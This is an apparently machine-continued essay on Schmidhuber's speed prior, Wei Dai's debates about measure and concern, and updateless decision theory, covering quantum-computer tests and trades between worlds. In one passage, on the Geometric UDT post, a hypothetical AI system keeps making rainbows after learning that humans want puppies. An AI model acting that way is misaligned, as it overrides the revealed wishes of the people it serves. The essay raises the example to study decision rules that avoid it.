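Schmidhuber replied the next day that FAST computes each bit of every universe as quickly as the fastest algorithm for that universe, up to a constant factor, and that Dai's alternative doesn't. He also pointed out that his paper doesn't assume machines more powerful than ordinary Turing machines, and in his view quantum physics doesn't require them. Duplicating forever leads to uncountable sets, and he rejected those because nothing suggests we need them to explain the world and they would make the explanation much more complicated.

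His point about FAST is correct for an ordinary machine, but Dai was asking why the host should be ordinary. The remark about power conflates what a machine can compute with how fast it can compute it. A Turing machine could eventually compute anything a quantum computer can. It could also compute anything Dai's computer can in finite time, since after k rounds of duplication that computer consists of 2^k ordinary copies. But a speed prior depends on how long computations take, so a faster machine can change it without being able to compute anything new.

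The appeal to simplicity is stronger, because a machine with a duplication instruction is more complicated than one without, and nothing in our physics multiplies like that. But the instruction takes a fixed number of bits to describe, while it changes the weights by a factor that doubles with every random event. Schmidhuber himself allows the Great Programmer resources "perhaps beyond those possible in our own universe".

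A better defence would have been to count total work instead of elapsed time. Schmidhuber motivates his postulate by the total resources a computation uses, including space, and 2^k copies working for one second presumably use as many resources as one copy working for 2^k seconds. By that measure, FASTER requires an extremely large amount of computation and FAST keeps its advantage.

This defence doesn't work for the prediction about quantum computers. A quantum host with k qubits doesn't need 2^k copies of anything, so it can take few steps even when a classical machine would need 2^k steps to imitate it. A speed prior defined on a quantum machine would give a world with large working quantum computers hardly any extra time penalty. If engineers build such computers, that will be evidence against combining a classical host with so steep a penalty on long computations, but not against penalising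 computation in general.

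## Is a speed prior a belief about the world or a measure of concern for it?

Schmidhuber treats S_Fast as a claim about where our universe comes from. Dai disputed the claim in December 2000, and a year later he raised a different problem. If every possible universe exists, a prior can't express beliefs about which one is real, because they all are. Members of the everything-list called the weight of each universe its "measure" and argued over whether the speed prior or something closer to M was the true one. Dai asked why the answer should affect anyone's decisions.

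### A bet across two universes

Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, describes two deterministic universes, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment gives the result "a" in universe A and "b" in universe B. Before the experiment, someone offers you a $10 bet at even odds that the result will be "a". Since the histories are identical up to then, you make the same choice in both universes.

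If you accept, you gain $10 in A and lose $10 in B. Weighting these amounts by measure gives

0.9 × $10 - 0.1 × $10 = $8

so the standard answer is to accept. Dai points out that this calculation assumes you care about A nine times as much as B. Someone who cared only about B would decline, and he sees nothing irrational in that. He thinks a person could decline even if A had measure 1 and B had measure 0.

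He therefore proposes dropping objective measure. In his proposal, all possible universes exist, and each person's utility function weights each one by how much that person cares about it. The choice of weights is "arbitrary and subjective". People then use a theory of everything to work out how to act, given the weights they have adopted. For example, someone who adopts the speed prior might conclude that they should act as if large-scale quantum computation were impossible.

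Dai (2001) had taken a step in this direction ten months earlier, in *no need for anthropic reasoning*. It imagines an oracle, a machine without consciousness that answers questions in whatever way best promotes some goal, such as social welfare. The oracle simulates all possible worlds, finds every copy of itself that is about to answer the same question, and works out what would happen if all the copies gave the same answer. Dai suggests that people can decide in the same way. Someone betting on a coin that has already landed can ask what would follow if all their copies, in heads worlds and tails worlds, made the same bet, without asking how likely heads is.

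Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, noticed that this still depends on measure. The oracle looks only for copies with "significant measure", and the bettor has to know whether the heads worlds or the tails worlds have more measure. Under the December proposal, the bettor supplies the missing weights. Mallah also held that any reasonable goal must depend on the measure of conscious thoughts. Dai replied that people can care about any property of the whole structure of computation, and that such a goal is unreasonable only if it is ill-defined, self-defeating or contradictory.

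### Does measure have to match experience?

Hal Finney, a software developer known for his work on cryptography, answered that the chance of experiencing a universe is proportional to its measure, so measure is more than a label. Without that link, he argued, a theory in which every universe exists would predict nothing and couldn't explain why we see this sort of world and not another. In the two-universe case, he told Dai, you will probably see "a", and you can't change that by deciding not to care about A.

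Finney compared Dai's bettor with someone in a single universe who bets on an outcome with a 10% chance because they care only about what happens if it comes up. He granted that this is rational in a sense but said it would usually end badly. Dai replied that such people would soon die out in a single universe. But if all universes exist, people who care only about B survive and do very well in B, while everyone who bet on "a" does badly there. Finney accepted some symmetry here but thought measure broke it, because we are more likely to find ourselves in the high-measure worlds and can't in practice observe the others.

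Dai and Finney also disagreed about whether utility should depend on one's own experience. Dai argued that if it did, everyone would endlessly re-run simulations of their favourite experiences. He added that people write wills and set up foundations whose effects they will never see. Finney replied that re-running good experiences might leave you open to unexpected threats, and that nobody could rule out in advance that re-running them was the best thing to do.

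To explore what could give one world more measure than another, Finney imagined two simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants. He thought that setting a parameter to 0.9 for one world and 0.1 for the other would have no effect on the people inside. Running one simulation nine times as often as the other might plausibly make its inhabitants' experience more likely, but he found this assumption as arbitrary as requiring measure to behave like probability. Dai answered that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs, and that it still wasn't obvious why they should care nine times as much about that world.

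In 2007 Dai described a case that separates expectation from concern. A mad scientist has uploaded your brain into a computer and will support your family if you correctly guess whether a fair ten-sided die has landed on 0. If it has, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer, and all of you will give the same answer. Across the ten equally likely results there are 100 copies, 91 of them in the case where the die shows 0. Someone who thinks of themselves as a random member of this group expects a 0 with probability 0.91. But Dai would guess "not 0", because that supports the family in nine cases out of ten. If the prize were instead a pleasant afternoon for each copy, guessing "0" would give more copies a pleasant afternoon. The probability is 0.91 in both versions, so the better guess changes only because of what the person wants.

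This answers Finney on what should guide a decision, but it doesn't explain why our experience has been so orderly. If every universe exists and none has more measure than another, some observers remember a lawful past and then see those laws fail in the next second. Finney can call their experience improbable, whereas Dai can only say that he gives little weight to what happens to them. But Finney has to stipulate the link between measure and experience. Philosophers who believe that every outcome of a quantum measurement happens in some branch of the universe face the same problem. Some stipulate that rational people weight the branches by the usual quantum probabilities, and others claim to prove this from axioms about rational choice.

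### The bank key

In January 2002 Dai gave the list a more practical example. Suppose a bank's encryption key is worth $4 million to you. You can try to crack it with a quantum computer that costs $2 million to build or a classical computer that costs $3 million. The classical machine will certainly work, so it brings a profit of $1 million. If the quantum machine works with probability p, its expected profit in millions is

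4p - 2

which is more than 1 only if p is above 0.75. (If you could still build the classical machine after the quantum one failed, you would lose $1 million in that case instead of $2 million, and the threshold would fall to 2/3.)

A buyer who believes in the speed prior expects large quantum computers to fail, so p is close to 0 and the classical machine is the better purchase. In Dai's example, a buyer who believes in a universal prior like M thinks both machines will work and chooses the quantum one because it's cheaper.

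Dai then describes the same purchase without an objective measure. Some worlds have histories that a short-running program can produce, and others have histories that need a long computation. Both kinds exist, but quantum computers work only in the second. The buyer knows they have copies in both kinds. The calculation stays the same, but p is now the share of the buyer's concern that goes to worlds where quantum computers work. A buyer with p = 0.01 orders the classical machine, knowing that each copy in those worlds will earn $1 million less than it could have. They accept this because they care very little about those worlds.

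Finney had "a lot of trouble" with this view and asked why anyone would care less about worlds that take long to compute. Dai replied that he himself saw no reason to, and that he cared about those worlds as much as ones that are quick to compute. He probably meant that he did not reduce a world's weight for its computation time, in which case he would buy the quantum computer. He can hardly have meant that every world gets equal weight, since infinitely many equal weights would have no finite sum.

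He still thought other people were free to choose differently. Someone might live both in a simulation and in a "real" world, for instance, and decide to care less about the simulation. Dai said this needs no more justification than a preference for abstract art over representational art. The comparison supports the claim that neither preference is a factual error. It's less convincing as a defence of caring less about the simulation, because a taste in painting harms nobody, whereas the weight someone gives a world determines how much other people's losses there count.

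### Could a small quantum computer settle it?

To Finney, which prior was true looked like an empirical question. He suggested building a small quantum computer. Failure would support the speed prior, and success would support the universal prior. He also asked Dai what a failure would mean if priors expressed concern, since a fact about quantum computers would not obviously change what anyone cares about.

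Dai agreed that it shouldn't. On his view, what the experiment changes is which worlds you can affect. Your copies in cheap worlds see the machine fail and buy classical computers. Your copies in costly worlds see it work and buy quantum ones. You can ignore the costly worlds after seeing a failure because your actions no longer make any difference there, even though you care about them as much as before. (This assumes that nothing in those worlds depends on what you do after a failure. A predictor like Omega could make something depend on it.)

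The bank example shows how much such an experiment is worth. Suppose a small test machine works in exactly the worlds where the large one would. Someone who tests and then buys the right computer earns $2 million with weight p and $1 million with weight 1 - p. The average is $(1 + p) million, minus the cost of the test.

| p | Profit from quantum computer | Profit from classical computer | Most a test is worth |
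|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $1.96 million | $1 million | $30,000 |
| 0.75 | $1 million | $1 million | $750,000 |
| 0.5 | $0 | $1 million | $500,000 |
| 0.01 | -$1.96 million | $1 million | $10,000 |

If p is one in a billion, the test is worth a tenth of a cent. So Dai said that someone who adopted the speed prior wouldn't bother to build even a small quantum computer, and would dismiss someone else's working one. The figures in the table are the same whether p is a probability or a share of concern. Dai acknowledged as much when he told Finney that he and Schmidhuber would do the same things if they adopted the same prior.

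Finney's test is also difficult in practice. By the estimate in the previous section, a small quantum computer should also work in worlds that take little computation, and an informative experiment might need about 400 reliable qubits.

Each prior already determines how to respond to every result, so an experiment can decide between them only for someone who gives both some credence. Suppose a person gives M and S_Kt equal credence and averages them. S_Kt(x) is never greater than M(x), because the time penalty only lowers a program's weight, so the average is between M(x)/2 and M(x) for every string x. Anyone who starts with equal credence and lets experiments decide has therefore already given every world that takes long to compute at least half the weight it has under M. If p is 0.99 under M and 0.01 under S_Kt, this person has p = 0.5 and would pay up to $500,000 for the test.

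### Who could be wrong?

Dai told Finney that Schmidhuber also denied that the choice of prior was an empirical question, though for a different reason. As Dai understood him, Schmidhuber thought it was a matter of logical necessity. Schmidhuber's own wording is weaker. In his lecture for Serious Science, he says "we assume" that our universe is a sample from such a prior, and logic doesn't require that assumption.

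Someone's choices alone can't show whether their time penalty is a belief or a form of concern, because expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility. S_Kt divides a program's weight under M by its running time t. Someone who believes M and instead divides the utility of each world by t gets the same products. In the earlier comparison, M put program A ahead of program B by a factor of 2^15, and S_Kt put B ahead by the same factor. A believer in M who divides utilities by running time counts a given benefit 2^30 times as much in B's world as in A's. After weighting by probability, the benefit counts 2^15 times as much in B's world, just as it does for a believer in S_Kt, so the two will make the same choices.

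Whether the speed prior is a belief or a measure of concern affects what would give someone a reason to change its weights. Someone who holds it as a belief relies on premises about how our world came about, for example that an ordinary computer with limited resources is running it. If that computer turned out to be a quantum one, they would have been wrong to give low weight to worlds with working quantum computers, and they would have a reason to correct the whole prior, including the weights of worlds that no one has observed. Someone who only cares less about worlds that take more computation has made no claim about the computer, so they would have nothing to correct.

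A similar difference appears if two people in Dai's two universes bet $10 against each other. One gives A weight 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, so each values the bet at $8. If the weights are beliefs, at least one person is badly mistaken, but if they are degrees of concern, both people get what they want, each in the universe they care about more.

Treating the speed prior as a measure of concern protects it from refutation but removes the main argument for it. Schmidhuber argues from limited resources that we should expect a short computation, but that is no reason to care less about the people in a long one. Dai told Finney that even if he believed a Great Programmer was running FAST, he would still ask why he should care about each universe in proportion to the speed prior instead of some other measure.

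Many people's concern depends on their beliefs. They care about a world because they think they or their children live there, and if they changed their minds about that, they would also change the weight they give it. For them, evidence against the premises of the speed prior would still be a reason to give it up. Such evidence would be irrelevant only to someone who cares less about a world simply because it takes more computation.

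### Weights as values in updateless decision theory

Dai later built this idea into his decision theory. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent considers a list of world programs and has a utility function over the list of their complete histories. Its probabilities express only its uncertainty about what those programs will do if it gives a certain output, which is a mathematical question. The utility function can include the weights of the worlds. For the two-universe bet, it might be 0.9 times the money gained in A plus 0.1 times the money gained in B.

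In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a LessWrong post from 2009, Dai compares four accounts of what the weights on possible worlds mean:

| What exists | What the weights express |
|---|---|
| One world | Beliefs about which world is real |
| All worlds | Beliefs about which world I am in |
| All worlds, to different degrees | How real each world is |
| All worlds | How much I care about each world |

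Dai finds every account arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, but anyone who examines a universal prior could work out which universal machine its owner used, and that information has to come from somewhere. Evolution might have given us a useful prior, but it would have done so through something like learning from experience, which itself needs a prior. He leans towards the fourth account because we expect values, unlike beliefs, to be arbitrary.

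One reader objected that this would license wishful thinking, because if no fact makes one set of weights correct, people could choose to care only about worlds where everything turns out well. The reply in the comments was that people don't have such preferences. Someone who became convinced that all worlds exist probably wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets, which suggests that they already care more about simple worlds. The reader called this a good point but returned to something like Finney's position. Wishing had never worked for him, and he took this as evidence that his future experience would also follow simple laws.

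The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy later made Dai's point about universal machines in a comment. She doesn't think there is a standard version of the Solomonoff prior, and considers an agent's choice among the versions as arbitrary as its choice of utility function. An agent that uses a speed prior must also choose how heavily to penalize computation time.

Once the weights are part of the utility function, the values of separate worlds need not be additive. Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, considers someone who prefers a television to a stereo but would rather have one of each than two televisions. Suppose this person has the same preference when the prizes go to copies in separate worlds, and values a television at 100 and a stereo at 70. If the two worlds have weights w and 1 - w, the weighted sum is 100 for a television in both, and 100w + 70(1 - w) for a television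 in the first and a stereo in the second. The second sum is always lower if both worlds have some weight, so no prior over the two worlds can reproduce the preference for variety.

Finney thought such a preference irrational when the worlds can't interact. His twentieth apple is worth less than his first because by then he is sick of apples, but one apple in each of twenty universes has no such effect. Dai replied that knowing what happens in other branches can change what we value in this one. But he conceded that his evolutionary argument for valuing variety applied only to copies within a single universe, and withdrew the broader claim in the thread's title.

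Not everyone who uses the theory treats the weights as values. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best policy in terms of the agent's prior beliefs. Dai has become less sure of the whole approach, and in the later post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* he writes that he is "really not sure" it is on the right track. One of his open problems concerns indexical values, such as wanting pleasure for oneself rather than more pleasure in the world. He says these values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with them would want to change how it makes decisions. He adds that updateless decision theory avoids this problem only by an implicit assumption. Finney's bettor has indexical values, because he wants to know what he himself is going to see.

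## What changes when a policy is chosen once under a speed prior and never revised?

Dai claimed that someone with a speed prior would neither build a small quantum computer nor be swayed by someone else's working one. His reason, which he gave Finney in January 2002, was that such a person would care more about worlds in which they had hallucinated the result. (Dai's message says they care very little about "fast-to-compute" worlds, but the argument only makes sense if he meant slow ones.) He thought Schmidhuber's view had the same consequence for belief, so that anyone who saw a quantum computer work should conclude that they were hallucinating.

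This sounds like the stubbornness of an agent that never revises the policy it chose at the start. To tell whether the fixed policy is the cause, we need to know how heavily the prior penalizes a hallucination.

### The price of a fake

Suppose two programs give the agent exactly the same observations, including the sight of a working quantum computer. One program simulates the quantum computer properly. The other runs a cheap world where quantum computers fail, and fakes this result. The quantum world takes 2^k times as many steps, and the fake takes b extra bits of program. The weights follow from the definitions that Filan and colleagues give, but the comparison is a derivation and not a published result:

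| Prior | Quantum world loses | Cheap world loses | Cheap world is heavier when |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | nothing | b bits | never |
| S_Kt | k bits | b bits | b is less than k |
| S_Fast | k bits | 2b bits | 2b is less than k |

If k is 100, for example, the world that takes less compute gets more weight under S_Kt if the fake is shorter than 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of program text. Under S_Fast, the fake has to be shorter than 50 bits.

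If our universe's program takes about 2^400 steps, as estimated earlier, k is practically zero for a small quantum computer, 1 bit at 400 qubits, 50 bits at 450 and 600 bits at 1,000. So Dai's claim is wrong about small machines, unless the rest of the world takes far less computation than this estimate. Dai got his result by assuming that quantum computers of any size fail in the worlds that are fast to compute.

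The decision to build a large machine depends only on k. The agent hasn't yet observed anything that would have to be faked in a world that takes little compute, so it assigns a probability of about 2^(-k) to the machine working. In Dai's example of the bank key, a test was worth about p million dollars for small p. At 420 qubits, k is 20, so the test is worth about a dollar.

The right response to a machine that already seems to work also depends on b. At Dai's prices, the agent should buy a quantum computer only if the odds are at least 3 to 1 that it works. Under S_Kt, this requires b to exceed k by at least about 1.6 bits.

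### What makes a fake cheap?

A world that takes little compute could fake the quantum computer by storing its answers in the world's program. Suppose a 1,000-qubit machine solves a puzzle whose 1,000-bit answer nobody knew but anyone can check. Storing the answer adds 1,000 bits and saves only 600, so the quantum world remains more probable. Storing the answers to ten such puzzles takes 10,000 bits, whereas running the machine ten times adds only about 3 bits to k. An agent that sees enough new, checkable answers will therefore reject this kind of fake, even under S_Fast.

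The program doesn't need to store the factors of a key if the world already contains them. It does whenever a bank makes the key by multiplying two secret primes. The low-compute world's program could include a routine that detects when someone tries to factor the key, searches the past for a number that divides it, and displays that number as the machine's output. Searching the past once adds only a bit or so to the time penalty if each check is quick. The same routine works for every key, so b is the length of the routine, however long the keys are. Nobody knows how long the routine would have to be, but a few hundred bits would be short enough to beat the 1,000-qubit machine.

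Tests designed to be easy to check can have the same weakness. *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) describes circuits in which the designer hides one preferred output string. Someone with a quantum computer can find the string by running the circuit a few times, while there are heuristic reasons to think a classical computer would struggle to predict it. This lets the designer easily check that the machine works. But if the designer already knows the string, a world that takes little compute to simulate can produce it by copying it from one place to another. A better test for a speed-prior agent would be to factor large numbers chosen at random, rather than numbers someone made by multiplying the factors together.

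Even then, the easily computed world could find the factors classically. In the LessWrong post *A computational complexity argument for many worlds*, jessicata (2024) notes that factoring a billion-bit number takes at least e^1000 steps with known classical methods, which is about 2^1,443. That would make the time penalty about 1,040 bits higher than for the rest of history. Storing a factor could add 500 million bits, and simulating the quantum computer directly would also add hundreds of millions. Of these worlds, the one with the most prior weight therefore has a classical factoring routine, even if the routine takes a million bits to write.

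In that world, the machine really factors numbers and will break the next key too. The agent would be wrong to dismiss the machine as a hallucination and has reason to doubt it only on problems the routine doesn't cover.

A real hallucination can carry a much smaller penalty, because it needn't contain correct factors and only has to leave someone convinced that they checked them. If this happens to one observer in a million in worlds that take little computation, b is about 20 bits. So a person who knows they can go mad might reasonably prefer Dai's explanation once k is in the hundreds. An ideal agent that never makes mistakes in arithmetic has less reason to prefer that explanation, since any factors it hallucinates must multiply to give the right number.

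Replacing a world with a fake that is faster to compute also can't save more than the original world's whole time penalty. A reader of *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?*, another post, worried that a speed prior would favour worlds that compute your brain accurately and only approximate everything else. If the alternative is an ordinary world that runs for 2^400 steps, such a program can save at most 400 bits. To be favoured, it would therefore have to produce a brain with a billion bits of memories from a short program, and the obvious short program is the one that computes the brain's whole history. Approximating distant stars is a more plausible way to save time, because a rule for doing so might take few bits.

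### Is a quantum world really costly?

The post draws a different conclusion from working quantum devices. If the prior penalises classical running time, then seeing quantum effects is evidence that an ordinary computer can produce them quickly. If it can, k is small and the effects don't need to be faked. Even someone who thought there was only a one in a million chance that such a shortcut existed would consider it more likely than a fake whenever b and k were both well above 20 bits.

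To support this kind of inference, the post gives a thought experiment in which a computer is simulating you. The computer pauses, works out the billionth digit of pi, and resumes at full speed if the digit is even or a trillion times more slowly if it is odd. Under a prior that penalizes computation time, finding that you still exist is evidence that the digit is even. Under S_Kt, this evidence would be worth about 40 bits, which is more weight than most people would give a mathematician's word. Anyone who rejects this way of learning about pi should also hesitate to infer from a working quantum computer that a fast classical algorithm exists.

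A different way to reduce k is to count observers. jessicata combines a speed prior with the assumption that worlds with more observers are more likely, so that a world's weight depends on its ratio of observers to computation time. If a quantum world contains observers in many branches rather than one, their number offsets its long computation time. jessicata offers this as a tentative argument that the other branches exist. A commenter in *It’s the program length that matters not it’s time or memory performance* proposes nearly the same ratio and concludes that quantum worlds shouldn't be penalised relative to classical ones, because the number of observers grows exponentially along with the running time. The commenter adds that such a prior would heavily favour low-fidelity simulations, and isn't sure whether that counts against it.

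A prior can also allow for doubt about the reference machine. *A computational complexity argument for many worlds* starts with a preference for a classical machine because it is simpler to specify, but says that overwhelming evidence should eventually lead us to prefer a quantum one. Suppose we give a share of 2^(-100) to a speed prior defined on a quantum machine and the rest to the classical version. The quantum world then loses little more than 100 bits, whatever k is, so a fake that takes 200 bits can't outweigh it. An agent that never revises its prior can do this too, but its prior has to include the quantum machine from the start.

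### An updating agent reaches the same verdict

Suppose k is 60 and b is 40. Before anyone switches the machine on, the world that fakes the result has 2^20 times the weight of the quantum world under S_Kt. Both programs predict that the agent will see a working machine, so seeing one doesn't change the ratio of their weights. An updating agent rules out the worlds where the machine visibly fails, but it still thinks a fake is about a million times as likely as a real quantum computer.

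The updateless chooser gives the same two worlds the same weights. Its payoff from buying a computer after this observation doesn't depend on what it would have done after a different observation, so the argument about the lamp applies, and both agents buy the classical computer. If later tests make the fake too long, both change their behaviour at the same point. For instance, the updateless chooser can choose a policy of ignoring the first three successes and trusting the fourth.

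So if dismissing a working quantum computer is a mistake, the mistake comes from the speed prior. Correcting it requires reducing the time penalty or choosing a different reference machine, because letting the agent update would make no difference.

### Trades between worlds

The two agents choose differently when events in one world depend on what the agent would do in another, as in counterfactual mugging. No published work appears to calculate how a speed prior affects such trades between worlds, so the following figures are also derivations.

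Take two worlds with 30-bit programs. The cheap one runs for 2^20 steps and the costly one for 2^50. (Worlds with agents in them would need far more steps, but only the ratio matters here.) Under S_Kt their weights are 2^(-50) and 2^(-80). The agent is in the costly world and knows it, having seen something that never happens in the cheap one. It can give up X units of utility. In the cheap world, a predictor provides one unit of utility if it predicts that the agent would pay in the costly one. The value of a policy of paying is

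2^(-50) × 1 - 2^(-80) × X

which is positive as long as X is less than 2^30, or about a billion. The table also gives the reverse trade, where an agent in the cheap world can pay for a benefit in the costly one:

| Agent | Most it gives up in the costly world for one unit in the cheap world | Most it gives up in the cheap world for one unit in the costly world |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless, S_Kt or S_Fast | 2^30 | 2^(-30) |
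| Updateless, M | 1 | 1 |
| Updating, any prior | 0 | 0 |

The two speed priors agree because the programs have the same length. If the program for the world that takes longer to compute were 30 bits shorter than the other program, S_Kt would give the two worlds equal weight, and S_Fast would give the slower one 2^30 times the weight of the other.

If utility is proportional to money, the agent in the hard-to-compute world would give up a billion dollars so that someone in the easy-to-compute world could have one. In the easy-to-compute world, the same agent would refuse to spend a dollar to provide a billion dollars in the hard-to-compute world, though it would spend 90 cents. Even if utility in each world is limited to between 0 and 1, the agent in the hard-to-compute world would accept a drop from 1 to 0 to raise utility in the easy-to-compute world by just over a billionth.

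Nesov's version of the mugging offered a prize 100 times as large as the payment. With programs of equal length, an updateless agent that uses S_Kt pays Omega only if the world with the prize takes less than 100 times as many steps as the world where it pays, a difference of fewer than 7 bits. The agent therefore behaves like any other updateless chooser when the two worlds have similar running times. It pays for very small prizes or refuses to pay for very large ones only when the running times differ greatly.

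### How can a cheap world predict a costly one?

The fast world runs for 2^20 steps, so it can't carry out the 2^50-step computation needed to find out what the agent would see in the slow world. To simulate the agent's decision, its predictor has to show the simulated agent a fake slow world. If the fake takes b extra bits to describe, the fast world's weight under S_Kt falls by a factor of 2^b, and the agent will pay at most 2^(30-b) units, or about a million when b is 10.

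An exact fake also changes what an updating agent does. The simulated agent sees everything the real one sees, so an agent can't tell from its observations which one it is. Under S_Kt, it would give odds of 2^(30-b) to 1 that it was in the simulation, where paying produces the prize. If it cared about utility outside the simulation, it would pay up to 2^(30-b) units, the same as the updateless chooser. The zeros in the table therefore require a predictor that works some other way, perhaps by proving a fact about the agent's program. An updating agent can then be certain it is in the costly world, so it refuses to pay.

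This also limits how far the two agents differ in practice. When faking the evidence takes few bits, a speed prior makes an updating agent doubt that it is in the world that takes more computation to run. When faking it takes many bits, the predictor has to rely on proofs about the agent, and nobody knows how many worlds that take little computation contain such predictors.

### The agent's own running time

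Hutter's model keeps the agent outside the world program, so the world's running time doesn't include the agent's. In Dai's model the world program has to run the agent's decision procedure, so an agent that thinks slowly makes its own world take longer to run.

This discounts worlds with predictors only slightly, even though they have to run the agent more than once. If the agent takes A steps and the rest of the world takes R, a predictor that runs the agent once raises the total from R + A to R + 2A. That is at most twice as many steps, so the world keeps at least half its weight under S_Kt. A predictor that reran the agent for each of the 1,023 decision points in the earlier ten-round example would add a penalty of about 10 bits.

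Under a speed prior, a world whose predictor uses a fast imitation of the agent can have more weight than one whose predictor runs the agent itself. Suppose the agent takes 2^60 steps to reach a decision, which is most of its world's running time, and a program with 15 extra bits can reach the same decision in 2^40 steps. Under S_Kt, a world that uses the imitation gains 20 bits for speed and loses 15 for length, so it is 32 times as heavy, provided that everything else in it takes few steps. Under S_Fast, it gains the same 20 bits but loses 30 for the longer program, so it is lighter.

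Whether these worlds affect an updateless chooser depends on how the imitation works. If the imitation would give the same answer as the agent under any policy, the agent's choice counts in both worlds. If it is a fixed table that happens to match the agent's past behaviour, the agent can't influence it. Worlds with such tables add the same amount to every policy's expected utility, so they don't affect which policy the agent chooses. They may still mislead an updating agent, because it can come to believe that it is probably an imitation.

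The problem is bigger for an agent that works out its policy by brute force, because its calculation leaves out every world that runs it in full. The method described earlier stops every world program after T steps but takes more than 2^T steps in total, so any such world must run for longer than T steps. With a margin of 0.01, the calculation takes about 10^32 steps. Filan and colleagues' bound gives all the worlds that take so long a total weight of at most 10^(-32). That is far less than the margin, so the margin guarantees nothing about how the agent acts in them. Raising T doesn't help, because the number of steps in the calculation always grows faster than T.

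If an agent finds its policy by brute force, the worlds where it finishes thinking may all fall within the margin. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that uses a shortcut, such as a proof about many worlds at once.

### Should the agent pay?

Someone who treats weights as degrees of concern, as Dai proposed, will find little to object to. An agent that gives up a billion units in the world that takes more computation is helping people it cares about a billion times as much as that world's inhabitants. This may be unkind to those inhabitants, but the agent hasn't made a mistake.

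The argument from advance commitment applies here too, since an updating agent with S_Kt would have agreed to the trade before learning which world it was in. A decision procedure "tiles" if agents that use it choose to keep it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory. These results are for agents that maximise expected utility, and they hold under particular conditions. Earlier work dealt with agents that have to prove their actions meet some criterion, and it ran into serious obstacles from Löb's theorem, which limits how far a logical system can prove its own proofs reliable. Tiling also doesn't show that an agent started with a good prior.

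One could also avoid the dispute by saying that paying is the best policy and refusing is the best action, so the two theories answer different questions. *Coherent care* attributes a view of this kind to Daniel Herrmann and finds a similar one in Will MacAskill's work, but argues against it. The distinction doesn't help the agent in the costly world, at least, because it has to hand over the billion units or keep them and still needs to know which standard to follow.

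The case against paying is stronger if the weights are beliefs. The exchange rate here, unlike the odds of a fair coin, comes entirely from a judgement about how quickly probability should fall with running time. If weights fall as 1/t^a, the agent pays up to 2^(30a) units, which is about 33,000 when a is 1/2 and about 10^18 when a is 2. An updateless chooser with the wrong a will pay the wrong amount every time someone offers the trade.

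If only one world is real, it is also unclear what the payment achieves. Schmidhuber argued for the speed prior on the grounds that we should expect a short computation. An agent with conclusive evidence of a long one has learned that this expectation was false, yet it pays as if the short computation were still a billion times as important. In the coin case, a defender of paying can say that the odds were right and the agent was unlucky, but someone in the world with the long computation might well conclude that the odds were wrong. Updateless choice in its standard form does not let that conclusion change the odds it uses, because it treats a discovery about the prior like any other observation.

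### Letting the worlds bargain

*Geometric UDT*, a LessWrong post, proposes a compromise that divides the prior into hypotheses and treats the choice of policy as bargaining between them. If the bargaining fails, the agent does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

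In the post's example, an AI system gives even odds to humans valuing puppies or rainbows, and will soon find out which. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 to a rainbow-lover, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 to a puppy-lover. If each cares equally about the world where humans want puppies and the world where they want rainbows, making rainbows in both has an expected value of 100, while making whatever humans turn out to want has an expected value of 95. An updateless system therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies. Bargaining between the two would prevent this, because a puppy-lover does better under the fallback and wouldn't agree.

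The same rule can be applied to the cheap and costly worlds. Suppose the agent can give up as many as 10 units in each world, and every unit it gives up produces 2 units in the other. The post doesn't discuss speed priors, so these results are again derivations:

| Rule | Given up in the costly world | Given up in the cheap world | Net gain in the costly world | Net gain in the cheap world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
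| Updating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Updateless, S_Kt | 10 | 0 | -10 | 20 |
| Updateless, M | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nash bargain | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nash bargain weighted by S_Kt | 10 | just over 5 | just over 0 | just under 15 |

In the weighted version, the weights under S_Kt appear as exponents in the product. Almost all the gains then go to the easier-to-compute world, but the harder-to-compute world never ends up worse off than under the fallback. The post notes that a policy chosen by bargaining also maximises expected utility under some prior, which it calls the "fair" prior, in contrast to the agent's original "honest" prior. In the weighted example, the fair prior gives the easier-to-compute world twice the weight of the other, whereas S_Kt gives it a billion times the weight.

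Bargaining rules out the original one-way trade on any terms, because the agent gets nothing in return in the world where it makes the sacrifice and would do better there under the fallback. For the same reason, the agent would refuse to pay Nesov's Omega if heads and tails counted as separate hypotheses. It might pay if both belonged to one hypothesis about a fair coin, so someone has to decide how to divide the possibilities into hypotheses.

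The post acknowledges another flaw, which is serious for a universal prior. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite utilities, every policy that gains under one loses under the other, so the product of gains is never above zero. The agent then has no reason to choose any other policy over the fallback, even one that is better under other hypotheses and leaves those two unaffected. A speed prior includes every program, so for any world where a predictor rewards the agent for paying, there is another, with a slightly longer program, where a predictor punishes it by the same amount. Ordinary expected utility can handle this because it gives the longer program less weight, about a thousandth as much under S_Kt if the program is 10 bits longer. In a negotiation where every hypothesis has a veto, the second hypothesis can block any agreement despite its low weight.

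*Geometric exploration arithmetic exploitation* discusses a rule that gives each hypothesis votes, not a veto, in proportion to its probability. The votes don't depend on how much utility is at stake, so the rule is somewhat resistant to hypotheses that predict enormous rewards. In the form the post proposes, the agent uses probabilities conditioned on its observations, so it would refuse to pay in the world that takes more compute. If it used its original S_Kt weights instead, the world that takes less compute would have nearly all the votes. The agent would then pay almost every time, even at a price far above the 2^30 units at which an ordinary updateless chooser would refuse.

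## How does the time charge treat long futures, very large worlds and the agents in them?

Printing a symbol takes at least one step, so a speed prior gives even the fastest world to compute less weight as its history gets longer. It usually gives less weight to worlds with more people too, because they take more computation. An agent that chooses its policy once therefore gives less weight to late rewards and large populations, unless it corrects for this.

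### A discount on later rewards

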